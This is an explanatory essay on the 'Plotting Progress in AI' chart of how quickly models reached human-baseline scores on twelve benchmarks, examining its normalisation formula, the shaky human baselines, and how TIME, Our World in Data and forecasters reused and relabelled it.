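# "Plotting Progress in AI": the chart by Douwe Kiela and colleagues of how fast AI benchmarks reach human-level scores

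## What Kiela and colleagues published in 2021 and 2023

*Plotting Progress in AI* is a short blog post by Douwe Kiela, Tristan Thrush, Kawin Ethayarajh and Amanpreet Singh, published in the summer of 2023 by Contextual AI, a company that builds language-model products for businesses. Its charts show how quickly AI models have caught up with people on twelve well-known tests. An earlier version of the main chart appeared in a 2021 research paper on Dynabench, a website where people write test questions meant to fool AI models. Journalists and researchers have since reused the charts as a picture of fast progress, but Kiela and his 2021 co-authors meant to show that the tests were becoming less useful and that good scores on them made the models look better than they were.

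### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a shared set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines the term more narrowly, requiring that a research community adopt the data and metric as its common framework. Most benchmarks are static. Their items stay fixed after publication, so researchers can compare a score from 2019 with one from 2023. A dynamic benchmark grows in rounds, usually by adding items that current models get wrong.

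The human baseline is the recorded score for people on the same benchmark, and researchers have no standard way of obtaining it. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) traces the human scores behind SuperGLUE, one of the twelve benchmarks. For a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, researchers hired online workers and kept those who scored at or above the median in training. Five workers then labelled each of 100 randomly chosen items, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. Such a baseline covers only a sample of the test, and a small panel's majority vote will usually score higher than a typical member of the panel.

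The charts by Kiela and his co-authors use a single human score per benchmark as the threshold for human-level performance. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose instead testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, giving them the same instructions and tools as the model, and reporting what share of them the model outperforms.

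Kiela and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models reach or pass the human score. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the same word to mean that the top scores are too close together to tell the models apart. "Loss of discrimination" is a clearer name for that condition. A benchmark can be saturated in the first sense but not the second, because models that have all passed the human score may still differ measurably from one another.

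### The twelve benchmarks

Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, a page on which the online publisher hosts the scores as a data set, has short descriptions of all twelve. In condensed form:

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | First plotted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | 2021 |
| Switchboard | Transcribe conversational speech | 2021 |
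| ImageNet | Sort images into predefined classes | 2021 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answer questions about a passage of text | 2021 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Do the same, and spot questions the passage does not answer | 2021 |
| GLUE | Complete a range of language tasks, such as judging sentiment | 2021 |
| SuperGLUE | Complete a harder set of language tasks | 2023 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation of a scene | 2023 |
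| MMLU | Answer exam-style questions in dozens of subjects | 2023 |
| GSM8K | Solve school-level maths word problems in several steps | 2023 |
| HumanEval | Write working code for programming problems | 2023 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | Solve reasoning tasks on which earlier models fell short of people | 2023 |

The benchmarks differ a great deal in kind and size. ImageNet has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, according to *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). GLUE and SuperGLUE are bundles of smaller data sets that other researchers had already published.

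Several of the twelve benchmarks exist because an older test had become too easy. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. They scored answers on F1, which measures how far an answer overlaps with the reference answer. People scored 86.8% and the team's own model 51.0%. Two years later a strong system could reach 86%. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) therefore added over 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not, and that system's score fell to 66%.

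GLUE went through the same cycle. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks into one averaged score, and models overtook the human baseline a little over a year later. Much of the same team then built a replacement, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and added six harder ones from an open call. They dropped candidate tasks that a standard model already did well on or that people could not do without extensive training.

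Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) released *HellaSwag* in the same month as SuperGLUE. They had machines generate wrong endings and used a series of models to select the ones that fooled models best. People scored above 95% on the resulting benchmark, while the best models scored below 48%. The team also proposed that benchmarks should evolve along with the models, so the idea behind Dynabench had been published before the platform opened.

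### The 2021 figure and the argument it opens

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues put their chart on the first page of *Dynabench* (2021). It has one line for each of six benchmarks: MNIST, Switchboard, ImageNet, the two versions of SQuAD, and GLUE. SuperGLUE is absent, although the text mentions that models already topped its leaderboard. The horizontal axis shows time. The vertical axis shows scores normalised so that every benchmark starts at minus one and the human baseline is zero, which allows tests with different metrics to fit on one chart. Kiela and colleagues interpret the chart as showing that models once needed decades to pass the human score and now routinely need only a few years.

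Kiela and colleagues accept that the field had made great strides, as the chart suggests, and that benchmarks gave researchers a common goal and a fair way to compare models. But they reject the inference that a model with a better-than-human score has human-like ability with language. Models with such scores, they write, "fail on simple challenge examples and falter in real-world scenarios."

The evidence comes from other researchers' work. One extra, relevant sentence in a passage could make a question-answering model give a wrong answer, and a single character could change a text classifier's output. Some models had also learned to score well without doing the task. *Introducing Dynabench*, Meta AI's launch announcement of 24 September 2020, describes a benchmark where the model must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a given context, but could score well from the hypothesis alone.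 In a benchmark of questions about pictures, "2" was so often the right answer to "how many" questions that a model could raise its score by guessing it.

Kiela and colleagues conclude that benchmark tasks are poor proxies for the abilities researchers care about. The tasks contain accidental patterns that make them artificially easy, and learning systems are very good at finding such patterns. Comparing models with the human baseline doesn't solve this, because the baseline measures how well people do the task and a model may be doing something else. On this account, a line that rises steeply to zero could reflect a real gain in ability or a well-exploited flaw in the test, and readers can't tell which from the chart alone. In a conference talk, *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela (2022) said that, given the remarkable progress on benchmarks, either "We are done" or "we have a measurement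 problem," and he had no doubt that it was the second.

Kiela and colleagues did not think harder static tests would be enough. "Challenge sets" of difficult items already existed, but results on them could be unstable, and many were too small to support firm statistical conclusions. On Dynabench, a person writes an item and the current best model responds immediately. If the model gets it wrong, other people check that the item is valid. For example, a positive restaurant review containing the phrase "to die for" might fool the model. The new items are used both to test models and to train better ones, and then a new round begins against the improved model. Meta AI compared this to an oral exam, where a student who has memorised facts for the written exam faces questions nobody could prepare for. The platform started with four language tasks: inference between sentences, question answering,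 sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

Kiela and colleagues list several objections to this plan. Items that people write to fool a model may look little like ordinary language, and training on them alone can harm performance on normal text, as earlier work on question answering had found. Annotators may also focus on one weakness of the current model while older weaknesses return unnoticed. Kiela and colleagues suggest mixing in naturally occurring data, and testing each model on all past rounds as well as on good static test sets. They concede that a future model, which played no part in collecting the items, might have different blind spots, and they offer no guarantee against this. They expected comparability to be the main obstacle to adoption, and answer that translation researchers already use a new test set every year and do not compare scores across years. That is a fair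 reply for people who want to rank this year's models, but it gives up the long, continuous lines in the 2021 figure, which require tests that stay the same.

### The 2023 post

Contextual AI's post does not give the day it was published, but it most likely went online between 31 July and 2 August 2023. The best evidence for the earlier date is the header image, which has a time stamp for 31 July 2023 in its file name and is stored in the website's upload folder for that month. Henshall (2023) redrew the chart for TIME on 2 August, in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*. The post could have gone online slightly before 31 July if someone replaced the image afterwards.

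Kiela, Thrush and Singh had all worked on the 2021 paper, at what was then Facebook AI Research. Ethayarajh had not, but he and Thrush had helped to create Dynaboard, a companion system for scoring models on more than accuracy. Singh had also helped to create GLUE and SuperGLUE. The post therefore came from people who had built some of the tests in the chart and the proposed alternative to such tests.

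"Plotting Progress in AI" opens by saying that AI has made relentless progress, "yet our ability to gauge these abilities has never been worse", and names static benchmarks as a major cause. Kiela and colleagues reprint the 2021 figure and note that scientists and publications, including the journal *Science*, had used it to show that progress was accelerating. They do not object to that reading, but they call the old plot "hopelessly outdated" and its data sets almost prehistoric.

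A second plot covers only benchmarks for language models, since those models had driven most of the recent progress. Kiela and colleagues start their commentary with GLUE, which they say models saturated within a year of its release. That is roughly right. Wang and colleagues reported a best score of 88.4 as of early July 2019, a little over a year after GLUE came out, compared with 87.1 for people.

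According to the post, the same then happened with SuperGLUE "even faster", which is harder to reconcile with the record. SuperGLUE came out in May 2019. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), published in March 2021, lists a Microsoft model at the top with 90.3, just above the human score of 89.8. The claim would be true only if a model had passed the human score by about the middle of 2020, and the post cites no such result.

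Researchers responded with much harder benchmarks, and at about the same time they changed how they tested models. Earlier models had usually trained on a benchmark's own examples first, and one GLUE task supplied 393,000 of them. GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, then showed that a model could learn a task from its prompt, with a few worked examples ("few-shot") or none ("zero-shot"). Testing this way gives the model far less help. Kiela and his three co-authors believe that this made the curves less steep, "albeit slightly". Their explanation is plausible, but the plot cannot separate the effects of harder questions and less preparation, because both changes came at about the same time.

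Kiela and colleagues saw the newer benchmarks rapidly approaching saturation by mid-2023. They describe HellaSwag as "basically solved", four years after models had scored below 48% on it. The exception was BBH, where models had covered less of the distance between the starting point and the human baseline than on the other tests. The word "solved" is surprising because the 2021 paper had warned at length against treating a human-level score as proof that a model can do the task. HellaSwag's makers had picked its wrong answers specifically to defeat models, but selecting hard items once does not seem to have kept the test hard for long.

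The third plot overlays the new lines on the old figure. Kiela and colleagues conclude from it that the pace at which benchmarks are solved after their introduction is still "significantly different" from what it was before "the AI revolution". They ran no statistical test, so readers have to judge the difference by eye. A short explainer gives the scaling formula and credits Papers with Code, a website that gathered published results, with making the scores easier to find.

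The rest of the post is about evaluation in general. Kiela and colleagues see a consensus that poor benchmarking is holding AI back, and they welcome "red teaming", in which testers deliberately look for a model's weaknesses. They describe the public release of models as a large-scale dynamic benchmark, since users find the failures and researchers build new tests around them. They report that in 2022 Dynabench moved from Meta to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its hardware benchmarks. MLCommons confirms the move in an undated announcement of a Dynabench working group, and the old code repository, Facebook Research's *dynabench*, directs contributors to a new one at MLCommons. Neither source gives a year, but Kiela already mentioned teaming up with MLCommons in the slides of his 2022 talk. He and his colleagues also write that the platform's adversarial data sets "remain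 far from solved", but they give no scores to support this.

After noting that some leaderboards rank the same models differently, Kiela and colleagues end "Plotting Progress in AI" with the problems Contextual AI was working on for business customers: false statements by models, missing attribution to sources, stale data and privacy. They expected the first three to be solved "in the not too distant future". This work gave them a commercial interest in presenting models as improving fast with a few fixable faults, in addition to their stake in Dynabench. However, the scores come from published papers, so anyone can check the lines on the charts without relying on the company.

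## How the chart is calculated and what its scale can show

### The formula

The explainer in Contextual AI's post gives the whole calculation in one line. For every result X on a benchmark:

normalised score = (X − Human) / |Start − Human|

"Human" is the human baseline, and "Start" is the best model score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The vertical bars make the difference between them positive. A normalised score of −0.5 means that models have closed half the original gap.

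Suppose the first model scored 60, people scored 90 and a newer model scores 87. The newer model is 3 points short of people and the original gap was 30 points, so its result is −0.1. If the first model had scored 80, the original gap would have been only 10 points, and the newer model would get −0.3 with the same answers. If the first model scored 60 but people scored 85, those answers would give 2/25, or +0.08, and the chart would show the model above human level.

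Researchers usually report results on MNIST and Switchboard as error rates, where lower is better, so the formula gives the wrong sign. A system that starts at 20% error, against 5% for humans, would begin at +1 and fall towards zero as it improved. Converting the errors to accuracies of 80% and 95% puts the start at −1. The explainer omits this step, but Contextual AI must have done something equivalent, because every line starts at −1. A denominator of Human − Start, without the vertical bars, would have given the right sign for both kinds of score.

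### Where the starting points and human baselines come from

SQuAD 1.1 has several human scores. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported 86.8, while *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* uses 91.22. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a competing reading test, gives 90.5, which it attributes to SQuAD's makers, and 80.7, which its own team measured with a different method. The best published model at the time scored 77.8. With the original starting point of 51.0, that model would be at −0.33 on the chart's scale using the highest human score and at −0.10 using the lowest.

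The starting point is no more reliable. Rajpurkar and colleagues got their 51.0 from logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method. The AI Index's record begins two months later, in August 2016, with a score of 67.75, so models had already closed more than 40% of the gap to the human score. Some of that gain was surely progress, but a team introducing a benchmark has little reason to spend months perfecting its first model, and a weak first model makes the early part of the line steeper.

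Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured GLUE's human baseline in *Human vs. Muppet*, about a year after the benchmark was released. Models had already improved from an average score of 70.0 at launch to 83.9, and they wanted to know how much room was left. Their participants were non-expert online workers who learned each task from short instructions and 20 examples, far fewer than models trained on. Nangia and Bowman call the resulting score of 87.1 a conservative estimate. With 70.0 as the start, the leading score of July 2019, 88.4, is at +0.08 on the chart's scale. If better-prepared people had averaged 90, the same score would be at −0.08.

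SuperGLUE's human score combines results from different teams. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, the human figures for four of the tasks came from the teams that first published those tasks, and SuperGLUE's makers, Wang and colleagues, measured the rest. Wang and colleagues had their workers check their answers against the correct labels during training, so the workers were better prepared than newcomers would be.

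ImageNet has the best-documented human baseline of the group, and it depends mostly on one person. In the ImageNet contest, a model may give five labels for each image and is counted correct if any of them matches. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues tested two annotators under the same rule in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The first practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more and made errors on 5.1%. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 and made errors on 12.0%. Almost half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category in a list of 1,000. At least one of the two was right on 97.6% of the 204 images that both labelled. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) adds results for five untrained people, who scored between 74% and 89%.

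The table below shows where each choice would put GoogLeNet, Google's winning model from 2014, which was 93.3% accurate. The starting point is the 71.8% accuracy of the winner of the first contest in 2010.

| Human baseline | Human accuracy | GoogLeNet's normalised score | First model past the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 81% | +1.34 | 2012 |
| Second trained annotator | 88.0% | +0.33 | 2013 |
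| First trained annotator | 94.9% | −0.07 | 2015 |
| Either trained annotator correct | 97.6% | −0.17 | Not by February 2015 |

The usual date for human-level performance on ImageNet is 2015, which means that the zero line is the first annotator's error rate of 5.1%. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported the first result past that line, an error rate of 4.94%, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. The annotator's figure comes from a sample of 1,500 images and is uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points either way, so it would be fairer to call the two results a tie. He, Zhang and colleagues themselves warned that their result did not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general.

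ImageNet's labels also contain errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images needed more than one label. Russakovsky and colleagues had noticed only five wrong labels among their 1,500 images. The 12% figure does not apply directly to the 2015 comparison, which used different images and allowed five guesses. Still, the corrected labels raised the accuracy of some conventionally trained models by up to 1.2%, and He and colleagues had beaten the annotator by only 0.16 points.

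Contextual AI does not specify whether its human baseline for BBH is the average rater or the best one, and the difference could be large. With invented scores of 50 for the starting point, 70 for the average rater and 95 for the best, a model with 75 would be at +0.25 against the average rater and −0.44 against the best. BBH was the only benchmark that Contextual AI singled out as lagging. A best-rater baseline could produce such a lag, but the post does not list the raw scores needed to check this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a newer reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part and to justify any human summary figure other than the mean, unless they summarise the model's results in the same way.

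These problems are common in AI evaluation. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found human baselines with small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no reported uncertainty. ImageNet's baseline has the first two faults, because one annotator set it using 1,500 images, while models were tested on the full set of 100,000. The whole chart has the third fault, because it shows the human baseline as a line with no margin of error.

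Romero and colleagues would replace the single human score with an estimate of the share of the world's population that could answer each item. They define an item's level as −log_B(p), where p is that share and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, an item is at level 1 if one person in ten can answer it and at level 2 if one in a hundred can. Hardly any test has a worldwide sample, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from groups that did take a test, such as the pupils in the international PISA school survey. Their best version had low errors when they checked it on groups with known results. The approach makes clear who "human" refers to, but its numbers depend on a model's estimates of how people who never took the test would do.

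### What a single score leaves out

Even with a perfect human baseline, each point on the chart would summarise thousands of separate answers in one number. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), which Kiela co-wrote a few months before the 2023 post, warns about such summaries. The paper describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing the same system only on light-skinned faces would have raised its score.

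The same article describes an AI system that was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. On a chart like Kiela's, this system would be above zero, and the missed cancers would not appear.

Two of the chart's benchmarks have this problem. In May 2019 the best models were only 3.2 points behind people on GLUE's average, but people were still clearly ahead on six of the nine tasks. On ImageNet, GoogLeNet and the first annotator had nearly equal scores but quite different strengths. Russakovsky and colleagues sorted both sets of errors by cause and found that about 37% of the annotator's involved fine distinctions, such as those between the more than 120 kinds of dog in the data, compared with 7% of GoogLeNet's. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, while none of the annotator's did. Part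 of the annotator's difficulty was having to learn 1,000 categories.

BBH comes from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Burnell, Schellaert and their co-authors point out that a plain average gives a task about sports as much weight as one about cause and effect. They recommend that researchers publish results for each test item so that others can break the scores down. However, they cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences and journals fully reported their results. Contextual AI could hardly have drawn a more detailed chart from the results available.

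### Years from release to human level

The chart mainly shows how long AI took to reach human level on each benchmark. When Meta AI launched Dynabench in September 2020, it said that researchers had needed about 18 years to reach human level on MNIST, about six on ImageNet and about one on GLUE. The table lists these figures beside the dates in other records.

| Benchmark | Came out | Human level reached | Time taken | Meta AI's figure |
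|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1992 | 2017 | About 25 years | None |
| MNIST | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 years | About 18 years |
| ImageNet | 2009 | February 2015 | About 6 years | About 6 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | September 2018 | A little over 2 years | None |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | March 2019 | About 10 months | None |
| GLUE | 2018 | By July 2019 | A little over 1 year | About 1 year |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | By March 2021 | Under 2 years | None |
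| HellaSwag | 2019 | 2023 | About 4 years | None |

The dates for Switchboard, MNIST and HellaSwag come from Voronoi's *AI vs. Humans*, a graphic that uses Contextual AI's data. It gives no year for GSM8K or HumanEval, on which models had not yet matched people. The two SQuAD dates come from the AI Index. Voronoi gives 2020 for GLUE, although models on the leaderboard had passed the human baseline by July 2019, so its years are probably accurate only to within about a year. Meta AI's figure of 18 years for MNIST would mean that models reached human level in about 2016.

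Summaries by Kiela and his co-authors simplify these records slightly. Kiela and colleagues wrote in 2021 of benchmarks taking "decades" to reach human-level scores, but that fits only MNIST and Switchboard, two of the six lines in their figure. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), which Kiela also worked on, gives about a year for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, but SQuAD 1.1 took about two years.

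For some benchmarks, the time to reach human level also depends on when somebody measured human performance. Russakovsky and colleagues published their human results for ImageNet in 2014, five years after the data set came out. If they had published only the second annotator's score, people would have learned then that models had passed it the year before.

### Does the chart show faster progress?

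The waiting times in the table fall from 25 years to one, but almost all of this variation comes from the benchmarks' release dates. The six benchmarks in the 2021 figure came out over 26 years, and models passed people on all of them within about four years, between 2015 and 2019 by most of the dates in the table. One burst of improvement in the 2010s would produce the same pattern as a steady acceleration, because the older tests had been out longer when it came.

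A recent benchmark's age also limits how long it can appear to take. A figure from 2021 could not show twenty years of progress on a test from 2018. If AI needed as long to reach human-level scores on a new test as it did on Switchboard, that test would be missing from any list of benchmarks where AI has reached that level. Contextual AI's plots reduce this problem by including unfinished lines, but a reader who compares only the lines that reach zero will underestimate how long new benchmarks take.

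Newer benchmarks also tended to appear when models were already fairly strong, so each point gained moved their lines further. GLUE started 17 points below the human score, and each point moved its line by about 0.06. SQuAD 1.1 started about 40 points below the AI Index's human score, and each point moved its line by only 0.025. Benchmarks with smaller gaps also seem to reach human level sooner. GLUE and SQuAD 2.0, with gaps of about 17 and 23 points, took roughly a year each. SQuAD 1.1 took two years, and HellaSwag, with a gap of at least 47 points, took four. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a steep line can reflect a small initial gap as much as rapid improvement in models.

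The gap also affects how far above zero a line can rise. A perfect score on GLUE would be at +0.75, while a perfect score on HellaSwag could be no higher than about +0.11. A line may therefore flatten just above zero because scores are close to the test's maximum, even if models are still improving.

The choice of benchmarks skews the chart in the same direction. Contextual AI picked well-known ones, and a benchmark usually becomes well known because many teams work on it and make progress. Tests that few people tried, or that nobody could make progress on, are missing. Designers also aim for a middle level of difficulty. In its announcement, Meta AI advises against tests so easy that they soon become outdated and tests so hard that every model fails. If designers follow this advice, they will keep producing benchmarks that the next few generations of models can beat, and the time to human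 level will depend as much on the designers' judgement as on the pace of AI.

The best reply to these objections is that the difference in speed between benchmarks is very large. Switching between ImageNet's two annotators moves its crossing date by two years, but errors of a year or two are small next to the 20 or 25 years for MNIST and Switchboard. A small starting gap doesn't fully explain the faster crossings either. ImageNet and SQuAD 2.0 both began about 23 points below human scores, yet models took around five years from the first ImageNet contest to close the gap and only ten months on SQuAD 2.0. A point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on the other, but it is hard to explain a sixfold difference by that alone.

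This reply supports Contextual AI's claim that progress was faster after the breakthroughs of the 2010s than before them. It gives much less support to the idea that the pace kept rising afterwards. HellaSwag took longer than either GLUE or SQuAD 2.0, and Contextual AI describes the newer curves as slightly less steep.

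## How others redrew the chart and what they concluded from it

Kiela and colleagues drew their 2021 figure to show that benchmarks were losing their usefulness, but many people who reused it wanted to show how capable AI had become. Contextual AI gives Matthew Hutson's 2022 feature in *Science* as an example. Later versions changed the scale, the choice of benchmarks and, most importantly, the labels. A line that reaches zero means that models have caught up with people on one test, but labelling it "Reading comprehension", for example, instead of with the benchmark's name makes it seem to mean that models can read as well as people.

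### From benchmark names to abilities

Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, was using ability labels by December 2022, about eight months before Contextual AI published its update. His version of the chart, in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), sets each starting point at −100 and the human baseline at zero. Roser concluded that AI systems were beating humans on tests in every area shown, but added that they still did much worse than people in some real-world uses.

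In an endnote, he also warned readers not to read too much into the steeper recent lines. The slope depends partly on when researchers began comparing models with people. If they had started testing language understanding much earlier, progress on it would look much slower. The World Economic Forum's *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?* (2022) reprinted the essay that month without the endnotes, and so without this warning. The reprint's heading for the chart describes AI's language and image recognition as "now comparable to those of humans". The current heading at Our World in Data makes the safer claim that these capabilities "have developed very rapidly".

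In April 2024, Our World in Data published a version of the chart with all twelve benchmarks from Contextual AI's post, again starting at −100. The table lists Our World in Data's labels and shows which benchmarks TIME had used in its chart eight months earlier.

| Benchmark | Our World in Data's label | In TIME's chart |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwriting recognition | Yes |
| Switchboard | Speech recognition | Yes |
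| ImageNet | Image recognition | Yes |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Reading comprehension | Yes |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension with unanswerable questions | Yes |
| GLUE | Language understanding | Yes |
| SuperGLUE | Nuanced language interpretation | No |
| HellaSwag | Predictive reasoning | Yes |
| MMLU | General knowledge tests | No |
| GSM8K | Math problem-solving | Yes |
| HumanEval | Code generation | Yes |
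| BBH | Complex reasoning | No |

Our World in Data gives a reason for each label, but some labels fit their benchmarks better than others. "General knowledge tests" is more modest than MMLU's full name, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, and makes it clear that the scores come from tests. "Handwriting recognition" is too broad for MNIST, which contains only digits. "Complex reasoning" fits least well. Our World in Data justifies it by saying that BBH requires creative thinking as well as logic, but the BBH tasks were grouped together mainly because earlier models did worse than people on them, so they don't necessarily measure a single ability.

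The scores on the page still end in 2023. The underlying record, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), has a change date of August 2026, but the data set is still the version from 2 April 2024. The page was online in November 2026, and its next update was due on 17 December. The scores are hard to trace because the page cites the 2021 Dynabench paper as the original data, and that paper plots only half of the twelve benchmarks.

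### TIME's increasing rate

For TIME's chart, Henshall moved the starting point to 0% and the human baseline to 100%. The lines keep their shapes. On this scale, 50% means that models have closed half of the original gap, but readers could mistake it for half of human performance. On GLUE, where the first models scored 70.0 and people 87.1, a model would reach 50% with a score of about 78.6, which is 90% of the human score.

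According to the chart's title, the rate at which AI surpasses humans is increasing. If "rate" means the number of benchmarks per year, it appears to have fallen. By the most likely dates, models passed people on six of TIME's nine benchmarks between 2015 and 2019, and on at most one more, HellaSwag, from 2020 to mid-2023. This count is weak evidence either way, but it doesn't support the title.

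The title could instead mean that models now match people sooner after a benchmark comes out. That is true of benchmarks from the late 2010s but doubtful for the newest ones.

TIME also left out SuperGLUE, MMLU and BBH, and Henshall's article gives no reason. The omission of BBH matters most, because it was the exception in Contextual AI's post. Still, TIME doesn't seem to have been deliberately exaggerating progress. SuperGLUE was one of the faster benchmarks to reach human level, so including it would have helped TIME's case, and the chart kept GSM8K and HumanEval, on which models had not yet matched people. TIME may have dropped the three because each is a bundle of varied tasks that is hard to name as one ability, although GLUE is a bundle too.

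Henshall's main claim, that AI progress is unlikely to slow down, hardly depends on this chart. He bases it on three inputs: computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. Training the Perceptron Mark I, a neural network from 1957, took about 700,000 operations, while GPT-4 took an estimated 21 septillion. Epoch, a research organisation, had found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Data looked like the input most likely to slow progress, because Epoch expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2026. However, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, thought that developers would find ways around the shortage, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that a lack of data would interrupt progress at about 10%.

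Contextual AI made no comparable forecast and ended its post by wondering what its plots would look like in a few years. Henshall's forecast was good. According to *Technical Performance*, part of Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, the share of problems that AI could solve on the coding benchmark SWE-bench rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. But Henshall based the forecast on what developers were putting into their models, and past benchmark scores can't show whether those inputs will keep growing.

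### Later uses in forecasting and policy

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, uses Our World in Data's version of the chart as evidence that progress had been fast and steady for a decade. The caption describes AI as rapidly reaching or exceeding human level "in many domains". He then extends the trends in compute and algorithms, adds the gains from giving models tools and letting them work as agents, and reaches a much bolder forecast, that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

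The chart supports the first step of this argument but not the last. It shows that models have repeatedly caught up with people on tests researchers expected to be difficult. It has no line for doing research, and a score above zero on an exam-style test does not show how close a model is to doing a job. Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore depends on his compute trends and his assumption that more compute will keep producing more general ability.

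He also overstates the speed. He writes that widely used benchmarks once took decades to solve and that now it "feels like mere months". The fastest benchmark on the chart, SQuAD 2.0, took about ten months, and by his own account MMLU took three years.

Aschenbrenner's prediction about GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, was much better. In June 2024 the best model scored about 60% and people with doctorates in the relevant field scored about 80%. He expected models to catch up within a generation or two. By September OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 70%, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts as matching the experts, though it is about 10 points below the expert score Aschenbrenner used.

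The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review written to inform governments, has a more careful version of the chart. It takes the six original lines from the 2021 paper, adds results for MMLU, BIG-bench and GPQA up to 2024, and keeps the benchmarks' own names. The report uses the chart to argue that progress has been rapid and has often exceeded experts' expectations. It also says that good benchmark scores often don't show how well a model will do on real-world tasks.

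Its caption also notes that some of the early results came from systems that were not general-purpose. In every version that mixes old and new benchmarks, the older lines belong to separate, specialised programs, such as those that can only read handwritten digits, whereas a single language model can take MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. A row of ability labels could therefore give the false impression that one AI acquired skill after skill. Adding GPQA also changes what "human performance" means, because its baseline came from specialists, while GLUE's came from online workers with brief instructions. Reaching the human baseline on GPQA is therefore far more impressive.

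*Final report of the IPCC of AI*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the review, is somewhat less careful. It uses a graph, probably this one, to illustrate the "accelerating pace" at which AI matches or exceeds humans. The review called the pace rapid, which is easier to defend.

### Whether a benchmark's name is the ability

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the best-known objection to ability labels, in response to a different chart. In April 2024 the journal *Nature* published a graph based on Stanford's 2024 AI Index, with a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. The graph's labels included "Reading Comprehension" and "Visual Commonsense Reasoning". Mitchell replied in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024) that a model can surpass people on a benchmark named after a general ability without surpassing them at that ability. She calls such names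 "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what a benchmark's makers hope it measures.

She gives four reasons why a high score can mislead:

- The test questions may have been in the model's training data.
- The model may have seen so many similar questions that it can answer by matching patterns, without more general reasoning.
- The test may contain shortcuts. One system that identified skin cancer from photographs had learned to look for rulers, which appeared more often beside malignant tumours.
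- A good score may not predict real-world performance for a model as it does for a person.

Mitchell's argument applies to the TIME and Our World in Data versions of the chart, which use the same kind of label, though she was not writing about the chart itself. The labels make it easy to draw a conclusion that Kiela and colleagues had already rejected.

Her first reason is more serious for language model benchmarks than for MNIST or ImageNet, where systems learned from a prepared set of images and researchers kept the test images separate. Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which may include published test questions, and Mitchell notes that outsiders can't check because OpenAI does not disclose its training data. Aschenbrenner disagrees, saying that leading developers work hard to keep test questions out. He cites an analysis by the company Scale AI that found no sign of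 overfitting at the leading labs. The analysis is reasonable evidence against simple memorisation by the best models, but it doesn't address shortcuts or real-world performance.

The *International AI Safety Report* takes a middle position. Some models trained on benchmark solutions, and two studies found that adding irrelevant sentences to simple maths problems greatly reduced accuracy. But models had solved difficult problems whose solutions were not in their training data, and a model that memorises some answers may still reason its way to others. A high score is therefore evidence of ability, but of a narrower ability than the label suggests.

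Mitchell's fourth reason weakens the comparison with people the most. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she points out that a test that works well for humans may rest on assumptions that fail for machines. An employer can learn a lot about a person from an exam result because people who pass usually have a range of related skills, but a model that can recall vast amounts of text may pass without those skills.

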